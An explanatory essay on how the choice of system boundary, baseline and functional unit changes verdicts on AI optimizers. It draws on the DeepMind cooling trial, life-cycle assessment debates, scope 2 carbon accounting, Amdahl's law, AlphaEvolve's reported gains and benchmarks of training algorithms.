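# Where to draw the system boundary when judging whether an AI optimizer helped

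## What a system boundary is and why the verdict depends on it

An AI optimizer is an AI system that people use to improve a measured quantity, such as the energy a building uses, the running time of a program or the sales of a shop. The system boundary separates the processes, people, places and period that an assessment counts from those it leaves out, so whether the optimizer is judged to have helped depends on where the boundary is drawn. Environmental accountants have argued for decades about where to draw it when assessing bottles, nappies and biofuels. Most of their arguments also apply to AI optimizers, though the effects of AI are harder to add up.

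### One saving, three percentages

In July 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind published the results of a trial in one of Google's data centres, where pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry away the heat from the servers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the team trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the building's energy efficiency. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that no recommended setting would push the plant past its operating limits. With the recommendations switched on, the energy used for cooling fell by 40%.

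Evans and Gao gave a second figure for the same result: a 15% cut in "overall PUE overhead". PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the total energy a building uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.12, every kilowatt-hour for the servers comes with another 0.12 for cooling, electrical losses and everything else, and that 0.12 is the overhead. Evans and Gao did not state the PUE of the test site. But Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, the company's running record of its data centres, puts the average across its large sites at 1.12 throughout 2016, and from that average a third figure follows. The table works it out for every 100 kWh that the servers use. (If 40% off cooling equals 15% off the overhead, and nothing else in the overhead changed, then cooling makes up 15/40 of it, or 4.5 of the 12 kWh.)

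| What the assessor counts | Without the AI | With the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 4.5 kWh | 2.7 kWh | −40% |
| All overhead | 12.0 kWh | 10.2 kWh | −15% |
| The whole building | 112.0 kWh | 110.2 kWh | −1.6% |

The saving is 1.8 kWh in every row. An engineer who wants to know how well the AI runs a cooling plant needs the 40% figure. Someone comparing data centre designs needs the 15%, and whoever pays for the electricity needs the 1.6%. The 1.6% would vary by site. In 2016, the yearly PUE of Google's campuses ranged from 1.09 in Belgium to 1.21 in Singapore, so a 15% cut in overhead would save between 1.2% and 2.6% of the whole building's electricity. The same cut would save about 6% at a PUE of 1.7, which Google (2018) gave as the industry average for 2017.

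Which of these boundaries is right depends on the purpose of the assessment. Haverkamp (2026), in *System boundary*, notes that an assessor who compares two products may leave out any process that is exactly the same in both. The servers drew the same 100 kWh with or without the AI, so leaving them out changes the percentage saved but not the 1.8 kWh saving. Leaving out something that the optimizer changed is far more serious. If the computers running the neural networks had drawn 0.5 kWh for every 100 kWh the servers drew, the net saving would have been 1.3 kWh. If they had drawn 2 kWh, the AI would have used more energy than it saved, even though the 40% figure would still have been correct.

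Moving the system boundary can also change a score while every machine runs as before. In late 2013 Google began to count more of its sites' infrastructure as overhead, including substations, water treatment plants, offices, staff canteens and gyms, and many of its PUE values rose slightly. Google said it could report a PUE of 1.06 or less if it left all of these out. On that narrower definition the overhead in the table would be 6 kWh, and the same 1.8 kWh saving would be a 30% cut. A few months later Google stopped reporting on Data Center A, a site it was emptying, because the load there had dropped below the company's threshold of 5 megawatts. This lowered the worst quarterly PUE in the fleet from 1.21 to 1.16. Google disclosed both changes, so a careful reader can correct for them.

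### Baseline, functional unit and costs that move

Each percentage also depends on a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the optimizer. Evans and Gao showed a typical day of testing on which the team turned the recommendations on and later off, so the comparison was with the same plant in much the same weather. Google's fleet averaged a PUE of 1.14 in the third quarter of 2016 and 1.11 in the fourth, because cooling takes more energy in summer. That 0.03 difference is larger than the 0.018 that the AI would have saved at an average site, so comparing August with November could have shown a bigger saving with no AI at all.

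Different baselines also make trials hard to compare. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind and Google at two commercial sites, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The buildings, the equipment and the people who ran it before the AI were different from those in 2016, and a plant that its operators already run well leaves less to save, so these figures alone don't show that the method had got worse.

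A fair comparison also needs a functional unit, which is the defined amount and quality of service to which the assessor relates all burdens and benefits. Guinée and Heijungs (2019), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment*, give the example of lamps. Comparing one incandescent bulb with one LED bulb is pointless because they differ in lifespan and performance, and what people want is light. A better unit is lighting a room of 15 square metres with 1,000 lumens for an hour. PUE's unit is, in effect, the kilowatt-hour that reaches the servers, but people who use Search want answers. A building full of inefficient servers can have the same PUE as a building full of efficient ones.

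Burden shifting means reducing harm or resource use in one stage, place, group or period by increasing it in another. *Life Cycle Assessment* (2006), a US Environmental Protection Agency handbook, gives the example of a process that stops polluting the air and pollutes waste water instead. In a data centre, water use needs checking because cooling towers work by evaporation. A controller that used the towers more and the chillers less would cut the electricity bill and raise the water bill. Evans and Gao reported only energy savings, so their results don't show whether any such shift occurred.

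If the extra water came from an aquifer that supplies a nearby town's drinking water, the town would bear an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to the decision. Externalities can be good. For example, when a data centre draws less power from a coal plant, the plant's neighbours breathe cleaner air. Externalities and burden shifting overlap, but they are not the same. A firm that lowers its power bill but raises its water bill has shifted a burden, and it may have hurt only itself.

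### Life-cycle assessment and the study of rebound

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) quantifies a product's resource use and environmental impact over its whole life, from raw material to waste. The assessor lists the processes involved, records what goes into and comes out of each, scales these amounts to the functional unit and adds up the emissions. Guinée and Heijungs trace the method to an unpublished study of drinks containers that the Midwest Research Institute made for Coca-Cola in 1969. Over the next two decades, firms used such studies to support their advertising, and the results differed greatly even for the same product. In 1991, according to the EPA handbook, eleven US state attorneys general denounced the use of LCA results to promote products before the field had uniform methods. Their statement and pressure from environmental organisations led to the international standards that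 began to appear in 1997.

The standards set out a procedure and left much of the boundary to the assessor. Making a television takes machines, which other machines made, and so on without end, so every study has to stop somewhere. Suh, Lenzen and colleagues (2004), in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches*, found that assessors typically had no scientific basis for what they left out. Tillman, Ekvall and colleagues (1994), in *Choice of system boundaries in life cycle assessment*, had concluded that processes outside a product's own process tree often influence the result more than the details inside it, which are what a firm knows best and can measure. Biofuels made the choice of boundary politically contentious. When farmers grow maize for fuel, farmers elsewhere may clear land to replace the lost grain, and a study can count that clearing or ignore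 it. Counting it includes a real effect, but the size of that effect has been hard to estimate. McManus and Taylor (2015), in *The changing nature of life cycle assessment*, report that the estimate of these indirect emissions for US corn ethanol fell from 104 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule in 2008 to 15 grams in 2012, as models and data improved.

The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that is lost because efficiency makes people use more. If engineers expect to save 100 kWh and extra use takes back 30 kWh, the rebound is 30%. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons described the idea when he observed that Britain burned more coal as its use of coal became more efficient. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply it to AI and argue that a count of the energy and water used in data centres will miss rebound,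 because it depends on how people adapt to the technology. An ordinary LCA can also miss it, because the functional unit holds the amount of service fixed and rebound is a change in that amount. In the cooling case, a 1.6% rise in the servers' load would bring the building back to 112 kWh. Only the part of that rise caused by the saving would count as rebound, since load that would have come anyway belongs to the baseline.

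### The five dimensions of a boundary

Tillman and colleagues wrote that assessors must specify a system boundary "in many dimensions", and listed the border between technology and nature, the geographical area, the time horizon, the production of capital goods and the links to the life cycles of other products. For an AI optimizer, it helps to regroup these and ask separately whose costs count, because an optimizer often serves one party and acts on others.

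| Dimension | An example with an AI optimizer |
|---|---|
| Which activities | A cooling controller saves chiller energy; the count may or may not include the computers that run it. |
| Whose costs | A coding assistant saves its user an hour and costs the colleague who reviews the code half an hour. |
| Which places | A navigation app speeds up the main road by sending cars down a residential street. |
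| What period | A maintenance planner cuts this year's repair bill by putting repairs off until next year. |
| Which kinds of effect | A video recommender raises viewing time; viewers may also sleep less. |

An assessment's boundary can be wide on one dimension and narrow on another. Google's PUE reporting counts an unusually wide range of on-site activities, including canteens. It covers the company's large data centres around the world, and its main figure covers twelve months, which evens out seasonal variation. But energy is the only effect it measures, and it leaves out off-site activities such as server manufacture. Evans and Gao's trial covered a single site. Anyone who calls a boundary "broad" or "comprehensive" should therefore say on which dimension.

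The dimensions also interact. When a firm puts off repairs, the verdict depends on the period studied. If the firm sells the building before making them, the verdict also depends on whose costs count, because the buyer pays for the repairs. An assessor who looked only at the seller's accounts would find a saving with no later repair cost, however many years the study covered.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

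Judging an AI optimizer involves choices structured almost exactly like those in environmental accounting. We have to fix the unit of service, the baseline and the boundary on each dimension before any number means much. The verdict will also be comparative. As Guinée and Heijungs point out, an LCA can show only that one product is more environmentally friendly than another, not that a product is friendly as such. Similarly, "the AI helped" is short for "the AI did better than what we would otherwise have done".

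Similar disputes arise over digital technology. Samuel, Lucivero and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Accounting in the Digital Industry*, interviewed 24 researchers, business people and others who work on the technology's environmental effects. Some feared the growth in the sector's energy use, while one energy analyst called such concerns "disproportionate". Suppliers kept their data to themselves or released it only under contracts that forbade publication. Even with access, the interviewees found it hard to separate one service's energy use from that of everything else running in the same data centre. Many wanted more data, but Samuel and colleagues argue that some uncertainty will always remain and that people have to learn to make decisions despite it. That seems right, at least for boundaries, because data can show how large an omitted effect is only if somebody has thought to look for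 it.

Adding up effects works well in parts of environmental accounting but carries over badly to judging an AI optimizer. Environmental assessors can add physical flows of one kind in a single unit. A kilogram of methane warms the climate about 28 times as much over a century as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, so an assessor can report 100 kg of carbon dioxide and 1 kg of methane as about 128 kg of CO2 equivalent. People who disagree about other things can accept that sum. But even in environmental accounting, according to the EPA handbook, combining climate change with toxicity or water use in a single score requires value judgements that natural science alone cannot supply.

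Anyone assessing an AI optimizer almost immediately finds effects that have no accepted conversion into a common unit. For example, a coding assistant might save a team 40 hours a month and cost $2,000, but also leave two junior programmers with less practice and let through one fault that exposes customers' records. The assessor can use wages to convert the hours roughly into dollars, but there is no accepted rate for converting the lost practice or the exposed records into hours or dollars. One manager may value the lost practice at a few hours a month and another at more than the 40 hours saved, and measuring those 40 hours more accurately won't narrow their disagreement.

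## Decide which question is asked and what the baseline is

An assessor can ask what share of existing burdens belongs to an optimizer, or how total burdens changed because somebody decided to use it. Life-cycle assessors answer the first question with an attributional assessment and the second with a consequential one. The answers can differ in sign as well as size. The assessor also has to choose a baseline and a functional unit, and either choice can make a small gain look large.

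### One power plant, two answers

Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, explains the difference with a Swedish plant that burns fuel to make electricity and to heat homes through a network of pipes. Suppose the plant emits 480 kg of CO2 for every 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) of heat and 1 MWh of electricity it produces together. An attributional assessor divides the 480 kg between the two products using a property they share, such as energy content or price. Heat gets half if the assessor uses energy content, or a third if the assessor uses price and electricity sells for twice as much as heat. Ekvall defends using price because expected profit is usually the reason for building and running the plant.

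A consequential assessor counts all the plant's emissions instead of dividing them between heat and electricity. If demand for heat keeps the plant running, another MWh of heat adds all 480 kg of emissions, but it also adds 1 MWh of electricity that another power station no longer has to generate. The assessor subtracts the emissions that station would have produced.

| How the assessor treats the electricity | CO2 for 1 MWh of heat |
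|---|---|
| Divides emissions by energy content | 240 kg |
| Divides emissions by price | 160 kg |
| Subtracts gas power at 400 kg per MWh | 80 kg |
| Subtracts coal power at 900 kg per MWh | −420 kg |

The plant burns the same fuel in every row. The negative figure means that total emissions would have been 420 kg higher without the demand for heat, because the coal station would have run instead. The plant doesn't take CO2 out of the air. If the plant runs for its electricity and throws away any heat it can't sell, the consequential answer for the heat is close to zero, since using it changes nothing at the plant.

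### Average and marginal data

An attributional assessor multiplies electricity use by the average emissions of the whole supply system. A consequential assessor needs marginal data, which describe the power stations that respond to a small change in demand.

A depot's 40 electric buses need 4,000 kWh every night. Drivers plug them in when they return, so 3,000 kWh of the charging falls between 6 and 10 pm. An AI scheduler moves all of that to after 10 pm. If the grid emits an average of 300 g of CO2 per kWh in the evening and 200 g at night, the attributional saving is 300 kg a night. But if gas-fired power plants emitting 450 g per kWh respond to changes in demand at both times, the shift saves no CO2. If gas responds in the evening but coal plants emitting 900 g per kWh respond at night, the shift adds 1,350 kg.

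Researchers in carbon-aware computing, who move computing jobs to times or places with cleaner power, have argued for years over whether to use average or marginal carbon intensity. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021) accepts that marginal figures better capture the cause and effect of such shifts, but uses the average because the marginal power station is so hard to identify. Google's own load-shifting system also used the average. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared both measures on two days a week apart in January 2023, and found that average intensity followed a similar pattern on both days while marginal intensity varied significantly. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025) rejects marginal intensity as a poor metric for both accounting and grid flexibility. These are good reasons for a scheduler to run on average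 data, but the average still doesn't measure what the scheduler changed.

The marginal effect also goes beyond the power stations running tonight. Over the years, demand influences which plants companies build and close. There is a tiny chance that one house's lighting tips the decision to build a whole power station, and the expected effect is 1 kWh a year of capacity for each extra kWh a year of use. Ekvall thinks these long-term effects usually matter more than the short-term ones, but they are even harder to estimate. Models of Swedish electricity give very different answers depending on future fuel prices and policies, and Ekvall concludes that the true effects of a small change "are and will remain basically unknown". As a workable substitute, Ekvall suggests assuming new gas-fired plants and then testing the result with old coal and old nuclear power, which lie near opposite extremes.

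Marginal data are valid only for small changes. If every depot in the country bought the scheduler, night-time demand might rise enough to bring different power stations into use, so a vendor can't calculate the national saving by multiplying one depot's saving by the number of depots.

### Why the less accurate method may be better

Ekvall starts from the premise that environmental assessment should lead people to do less damage, and derives five criteria for a good method. It should be feasible, so that assessors can afford it and find the data. It should be accurate enough to lead to the right decision more often than not. It should be comprehensible. It should be inspiring, meaning that decision-makers find the result relevant and credible enough to act on. It should also be robust, meaning that the result depends little on who did the study.

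Roughly, Ekvall finds the consequential method more accurate but the attributional method better in every other respect. Most databases hold average data, which the attributional method uses. Managers find marginal production and market models hard to follow, and they may not accept responsibility for effects at firms they have no contract with. A consequential study that includes all its uncertainty will rarely reach a clear conclusion, which helps anyone who wants to delay a decision.

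Consequential studies may be more accurate in principle, but they may not guide decisions better in practice. As assessors refine an attributional study, its result settles towards one figure. But adding one more causal link to a consequential study can reverse its result, and nobody knows whether the next link would reverse it again.

Still, an attributional study can mislead people who use it to make decisions. In Norway and Sweden, where little power comes from fossil fuels, average data can suggest that efficient appliances bring little environmental benefit. But those countries share a grid and a market with others, so power saved there may replace fossil generation elsewhere. Ekvall doubts that a consequential study would lead to that mistake.

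### Which question a verdict answers

Judging whether the optimizer helped means comparing outcomes with and without it, so the question is consequential, and dividing up existing burdens can't answer it. Schaubroeck (2023), in *Relevance of attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, gives the example of a product in a shop. An attributional study of the product covers its manufacture, but a consequential study of the decision to buy it does not, because the purchase can't change the past. Similarly, a depot that starts using a trained scheduler can't undo the training, though its fee may help pay for the next model.

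Ekvall and Weidema (2004), in *System boundaries and input data in consequential life cycle inventory analysis*, describe the consequential model as a chain of causes that starts at the decision and includes whatever it affects, inside or outside the product's life cycle. Tillman and colleagues found that processes outside the direct chain often matter more than details within it, and under this model that finding is especially important for optimizers. The depot can meter the scheduler's computer to the watt, but that computer might use only 2 kWh a night, while the response of distant power stations to the 3,000 kWh it shifts could raise or lower emissions by more than a tonne of CO2.

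The case for attributional answers is that an auditor can check them against meters, invoices and contracts, whereas nobody can measure what would have happened otherwise. Attributional answers are also harder to abuse. A consultant working for the scheduler's vendor could report a huge saving by assuming that the evening's marginal power came from coal and the night's from wind. If a published rule fixes which average to use, two assessors should get nearly the same figure, whoever pays them.

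Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues add in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* (2022) that people use assessments for more than decisions, such as learning which stage of a life cycle contributes most. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) takes the attributional approach to the research, development and training behind a speech-and-text model called Moshi. That approach suits a study of what the work consumed, but would not suit a study of whether Moshi's users ended up using less energy.

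Finnveden and colleagues also warn against adding attributional results together. The same diesel can appear in an assessment of the fuel, of the truck that burns it and of the waste service that runs the truck. Likewise, if the vendor, the depot and the electricity company each report the depot's saving as their own, a regulator who adds up the reports will count it three times.

Finnveden and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between attributional and consequential methods, and many real studies fall between the two. For an optimizer, I think attributional data is best used as evidence within a consequential verdict. The assessor reports what the meters recorded, then separately states what would have happened without the optimizer and why.

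### The dispute over companies' electricity accounts

The same two questions arise in a dispute over how companies report emissions from their electricity. The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol writes some of the most widely used rules for corporate emissions accounts. Since 2015 it has required two figures for "scope 2", the emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that a company buys and uses. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure reflects the company's energy contracts, so a company that buys enough wind or solar certificates can report zero.

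The choice of carbon figure can change whether a scheduler appears to help. *The Green Mirage* (2024) evaluates the same scheduling decisions with location-based and market-based figures and gets different carbon savings. Under market-based accounting, moving a job to a sunny hour can raise a company's emissions, because other buyers may already have claimed the solar power.

Under the 2015 rules, companies have generally used certificates from any time in the same year and from anywhere in a national or even multi-country market. A company that uses 1 MWh every hour could therefore buy 24 MWh of solar certificates a day and report zero emissions, even though it also uses power at night. The GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* proposes matching certificates to use hour by hour, and accepting them only from places that could plausibly deliver the power. If the sun shone for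 ten hours, the company would have to account for the other 14 MWh. At 400 kg of CO2 per MWh, that is 5.6 tonnes a day. Smaller organisations would be exempt from hourly matching.

The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for both requirements, especially among companies and industry groups, while NGOs and academics were split on hourly matching. But the GHG Protocol's longer *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) shows that most of the 770 respondents who commented on the new definition of scope 2 wanted to anchor it in attributional accounting. Respondents broadly agreed on the kind of account but disagreed about what it should require companies to do.

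The GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the minutes of the July meeting, sorts the responses into two theories of change. Under the "Three Pillars" theory, certificates should match a company's electricity use in time and place and come from additional clean generation, so that demand pays for new capacity where and when people need it. Under the "Market Expansion" theory, annual matching and wide or no geographical limits keep the market easy to enter, which brings more money into renewable energy worldwide. Both are predictions about how companies would respond to a rule, so they are consequential claims about an attributional account, and more precise meters would not settle which is right.

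Critics object that the stricter rules would make zero emissions harder to report. The Clean Air Task Force agrees, but calls this a strength in a June 2026 open letter (CATF, 2026). It argues that the difficulty may push companies to also pursue other ways of cutting emissions, which they should report separately.

In a straw poll on 14 July 2026, a supermajority of the board supported developing two market-based metrics with different requirements and permitted claims. The board made no formal decision, and whether companies must report both metrics remains open. Later that month, GHG Protocol (2026) advised companies that want to start early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their actions separately, without netting one against another. It plans another consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard for the end of 2028.

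The argument was still going in October, when Worland (2026), in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight*, described executives turning guarded or silent when the subject came up. Some of the pressure for hourly data now comes from the SBTi, which sets standards for corporate climate targets. Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, reports that it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour.

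Anyone assessing an optimizer can adopt the rule against netting straight away. The depot would report the scheduler's metered 2 kWh on one line and the estimated change in power-station emissions on another. A reader who rejects the estimate can still use the meter reading.

### Choose the baseline

Without the optimizer, people might have used no tool, kept an existing tool, given the job to a competent person or adopted a simple method without AI. Each of these is a possible baseline.

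Suppose the bus depot pays 30 cents per kWh from 6 to 10 pm and an average of 12 cents later at night. A supervisor could read the price list and set the charging times by hand, or a cheap timer could start every charger at 10 pm. The AI scheduler looks for the cheapest hours and costs $15 a night. The table gives the cost of putting 4,000 kWh into the buses, ignoring the small price of the timer.

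| Method | Electricity | Labour or fee | Total per night | Saving with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in on return | $1,020 | $0 | $1,020 | $549 (54%) |
| Supervisor sets the times | $465 | $25 | $490 | $19 (4%) |
| Timer starts at 10 pm | $480 | $0 | $480 | $9 (2%) |
| AI scheduler | $456 | $15 | $471 | |

The vendor can truthfully advertise a 54% saving over the old practice, but $540 of the $549 saved comes from not charging in the evening, which the timer would have done without AI.

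The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone reviewing last year's results should ask what the depot would have done without the scheduler. If nobody would have fitted a timer, the scheduler saved $549 a night. A manager deciding what to buy should compare the scheduler with the best available alternative, and by that comparison it is worth $9. At a depot that already has timers, they are the baseline for both purposes.

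Baselines also change over time. Suppose the depot would have fitted timers after a year anyway because of high bills. The scheduler then saves $549 a night in the first year and $9 a night after that, or about $214,000 over five years. An assessor who assumed the old practice would have continued for all five years would report about $1 million.

A fair human baseline is the person who would otherwise have done the job, with the time and information that person would normally have. Almost any software will look good against a supervisor who is at the end of a double shift and doesn't have the price list. A specialist in electricity trading might beat the scheduler, but no depot would pay one to manage bus charging.

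The depot can test part of this directly by tossing a coin each evening to choose between the timer and the scheduler. A few months of bills will show the difference in cost. This test measures only the depot's own costs, so the depot would still have to estimate how the power stations respond.

### Put quality into the functional unit

The table assumes that every method delivers 4,000 kWh. Suppose instead that the scheduler delivered only 3,800 kWh, at the same price as with the timer, 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity bill would be $456, 5% less than the timer's. The scheduler would cost less per night of charging only because it delivered less energy, and the $15 fee would make it more expensive per kilowatt-hour.

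Even the kilowatt-hour doesn't capture how the charge is divided among the buses, which matters to the depot. If the missing 200 kWh were spread evenly, each bus would be short 5 kWh, and perhaps nobody would notice. If it all came from two buses, neither would have received any charge. A better functional unit is 40 buses ready at 6 am with enough charge for their routes.

When two alternatives deliver different services, the assessor has to make the services equal before comparing the alternatives. Finnveden and colleagues discuss a waste incinerator that also generates electricity and a rival process that only treats waste. The assessor can count only the share of the incinerator's burdens that belongs to treating waste, add the burdens of separate electricity generation to the rival's, or subtract those burdens from the incinerator's.

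The simplest way to correct the depot comparison is to add the cost of the missing charge. If a daytime fast charger supplies the 200 kWh at 40 cents per kWh, this adds $80 and brings the scheduler's total to $551 a night. That is $71 more than the timer, before counting any late buses.

Leaving out quality can also hide a real gain. If the scheduler warmed the buses before the drivers arrived and the timer did not, only the scheduler's electricity bill would include the warming. If the depot wants the buses warm, the assessor should add the cost of warming them to the timer's side. It helps to settle such points before the trial starts, because once the bills are in, everyone knows which definition of "ready" favours which method.

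## Convert a gain in one component into a gain for the whole

An optimizer may improve only one part of a system, even when the comparison uses a fair baseline and a fixed unit of service. Vendors tend to report the gain for that part, but the buyer pays for the whole system. To calculate the gain for the whole, an assessor needs to know the part's share of the total.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented an argument about how far a faster component can speed up a whole computation. If a component takes a share *p* of the total time and somebody makes it *s* times faster, the whole becomes

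1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. The first term, 1 − *p*, is the time that everything else takes, and *p*/*s* is what remains of the component's own time. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes and one component takes 10 of them, so *p* is 0.1. Doubling the component's speed saves 5 minutes, or 5% of the total, and the whole job runs 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times faster. If the component took no time at all, the job would still take 90 minutes, so an optimizer that works only on this component can never save more than 10%. Returns also diminish. After the first doubling the component takes 5 minutes out of 95, and doubling its speed again saves only 2.6%.

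The same arithmetic applies to energy and money. DeepMind's 40% cut in cooling energy, for example, reduced the building's total energy use by only 1.6%.

The law assumes that the parts run one after another. If a program loads its next batch of data while still processing the last one, and the loading always finishes first, then faster loading saves no time. The law also assumes a fixed amount of work. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems. If someone always gives the job 100 minutes, the faster component could do twice as much work in its 10 minutes. The job would produce more in the same time, so an assessor who measures only time would miss the gain.

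### AlphaEvolve's percentages

In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, automated tests score the results, and the best programs go into the prompts for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced several gains inside Google, and a white paper of the same name gives the details. Each reported percentage is a fraction of a different quantity.

| Reported gain | What it is a fraction of |
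|---|---|
| 23% | The speed of a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models |
| 1% | Gemini's overall training time |
| 0.7% | The computing resources of Google's whole fleet |
| 32% | The speed of an attention kernel in one configuration of one model |

A kernel is a small program written to run fast on a particular chip. The first two rows describe the same kernel improvement, a better rule for cutting large multiplications into pieces. Amdahl's law can be solved for the kernel's share of the total training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7% less time, so if that saved 1% of the training time, the kernel must have taken about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5%. These estimates assume that the 23% average reflects how often training uses each size of multiplication.

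The 0.7% comes from scheduling. When a machine runs out of memory but still has spare processor capacity, no new job can use that capacity, which engineers call stranded. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that ranks machines for each incoming job. Google tested the formula in a simulator on workloads not used in the search, then confirmed the result across the fleet, using its previous formula as the baseline.

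The scheduling formula's 0.7% is the smallest number in the table, but it may be the largest gain. If training Gemini took a tenth of Google's computing, a share chosen only for illustration, the 1% cut would free 0.1% of the fleet, a seventh of what the scheduling formula recovers. The 1% and the 0.7% can't be added because they are percentages of different totals.

The white paper reports a 32% speedup for the attention kernel and a 15% speedup for the steps just before and after it, but gives no figure for the whole model. If the kernel took a fifth of the model's running time, its speedup would cut the total by just under 5%.

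A component's gain can also disappear before it reaches the whole. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the design of an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. According to the white paper, the software that later turns such designs into circuits made the same improvement independently. The source design got better, but on this point the finished chip would have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. The benefit claimed in the white paper is that the improvement came earlier in the design process.

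The gain can also be measured in engineers' time. According to both the white paper and the announcement, optimizing a kernel now takes days with AlphaEvolve. The earlier figure is several months in the white paper and weeks in the announcement. The time saved brings a new Gemini model sooner only if the rest of the project was waiting for the kernel.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports later results, and they need the same treatment:

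- The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4% and saves over 15,000 km a year. If the 10.4% is a cut in distance, the routes in question came to about 144,000 km a year, which a reader could compare with everything the company moves.
- Google's Spanner database now has 20% less "write amplification", the ratio of data written to storage to data in the original request. That says how much less it writes, but not how much less it costs to run.
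- The software company Schrödinger made the machine-learning models it uses to simulate molecules about four times faster. One of its technical leads says this lets companies screen candidate molecules in days instead of months. A 60-day project would fall to 15 days if the simulations took all of the time, but only to about 38 if they took half.

### Faster training algorithms

A training algorithm is the rule that adjusts a neural network's parameters as it learns. Researchers also call these rules "optimizers", although people design most of them and they aren't AI optimizers in the sense used here. They make a good test case because researchers have closely studied how to compare them.

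AdamW has long been the standard algorithm for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Researchers proposing rivals have claimed that their algorithms are 1.4 to 2 times faster. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten rivals against AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that helped, and repeated this until no change helped. They ran the full search on smaller models and used the results to predict good settings for the largest. To measure a speedup, they worked out how much data AdamW would have needed to reach the rival's loss (the error in predicting text) and divided it by the amount the rival used.

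No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times faster than AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1 times faster. Weak baselines partly explain the larger speedups reported earlier. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model by changing only the learning rate. A paper that tuned its own algorithm but not AdamW could have reported a twofold speedup that had nothing to do with the new algorithm.

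Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair, because different optimizers can need different settings. Lion, which was found by automated search, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. When Wen and colleagues tuned both, Lion was about as fast as AdamW.

Rival optimizers' advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. Extrapolating from smaller models, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon, one of the strongest rivals, would end up slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a standard amount of data. Even at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's lower loss no longer came with better benchmark scores. After the longest runs, AdamW's model averaged 67.15 on ten benchmarks and Muon's averaged 66.98.

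Small gains in pretraining can still be valuable because pretraining can account for nearly all of a model's training cost. Wen and colleagues put its share at over 95% for DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model. By Amdahl's law, reducing 95% of the cost by a factor of 1.1 saves 8.6% of the total, far more than the 1% saved by AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel.

Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Google DeepMind doesn't say how well Klarna had tuned its earlier setup. If changing the learning rate would have produced much of the gain, AlphaEvolve's result should be compared with what a competent engineer could achieve in a week of work.

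### Steps, hours or total compute

Wen and colleagues compared algorithms by the amount of training data they needed, which is the same as counting steps when the batch size is fixed. They chose this measure because good programming can keep the extra computation in each step below 10%. An increase of nearly 10% in the time per step would only slightly reduce a 1.4-fold speedup, but it would almost eliminate a 1.1-fold speedup.

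Suppose a firm already has good settings for its old algorithm. A new algorithm needs 20% fewer steps, but each step takes 10% longer, and finding good settings for it uses 300 chip-hours of trial runs.

| Method | Steps | Hours for the final run | Chip-hours for the final run | Chip-hours with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm, 100 chips | 100,000 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Old algorithm, 200 chips | 100,000 | 5.5 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
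| New algorithm, 100 chips | 80,000 | 8.8 | 880 | 1,180 |

The new algorithm saves 20% of the steps and 12% of the time, but the first project uses 18% more computing once tuning is included. If the settings carry over to later projects, the total savings exceed the computing spent on tuning by the third. A time means little unless the hardware is also reported. As the middle row shows, the firm could nearly halve its waiting time by renting more chips and keeping the old algorithm.

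*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argued that progress had stalled because there was no convincing way to compare training algorithms. It introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long an algorithm takes to reach a set quality on fixed hardware. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of an AlgoPerf competition, the timings account for all task-specific tuning. Entries in the self-tuning category have to find their settings during the run on a single machine, so the search counts toward their time. The organisers therefore gave them three times the time budget of entries that relied on outside tuning.

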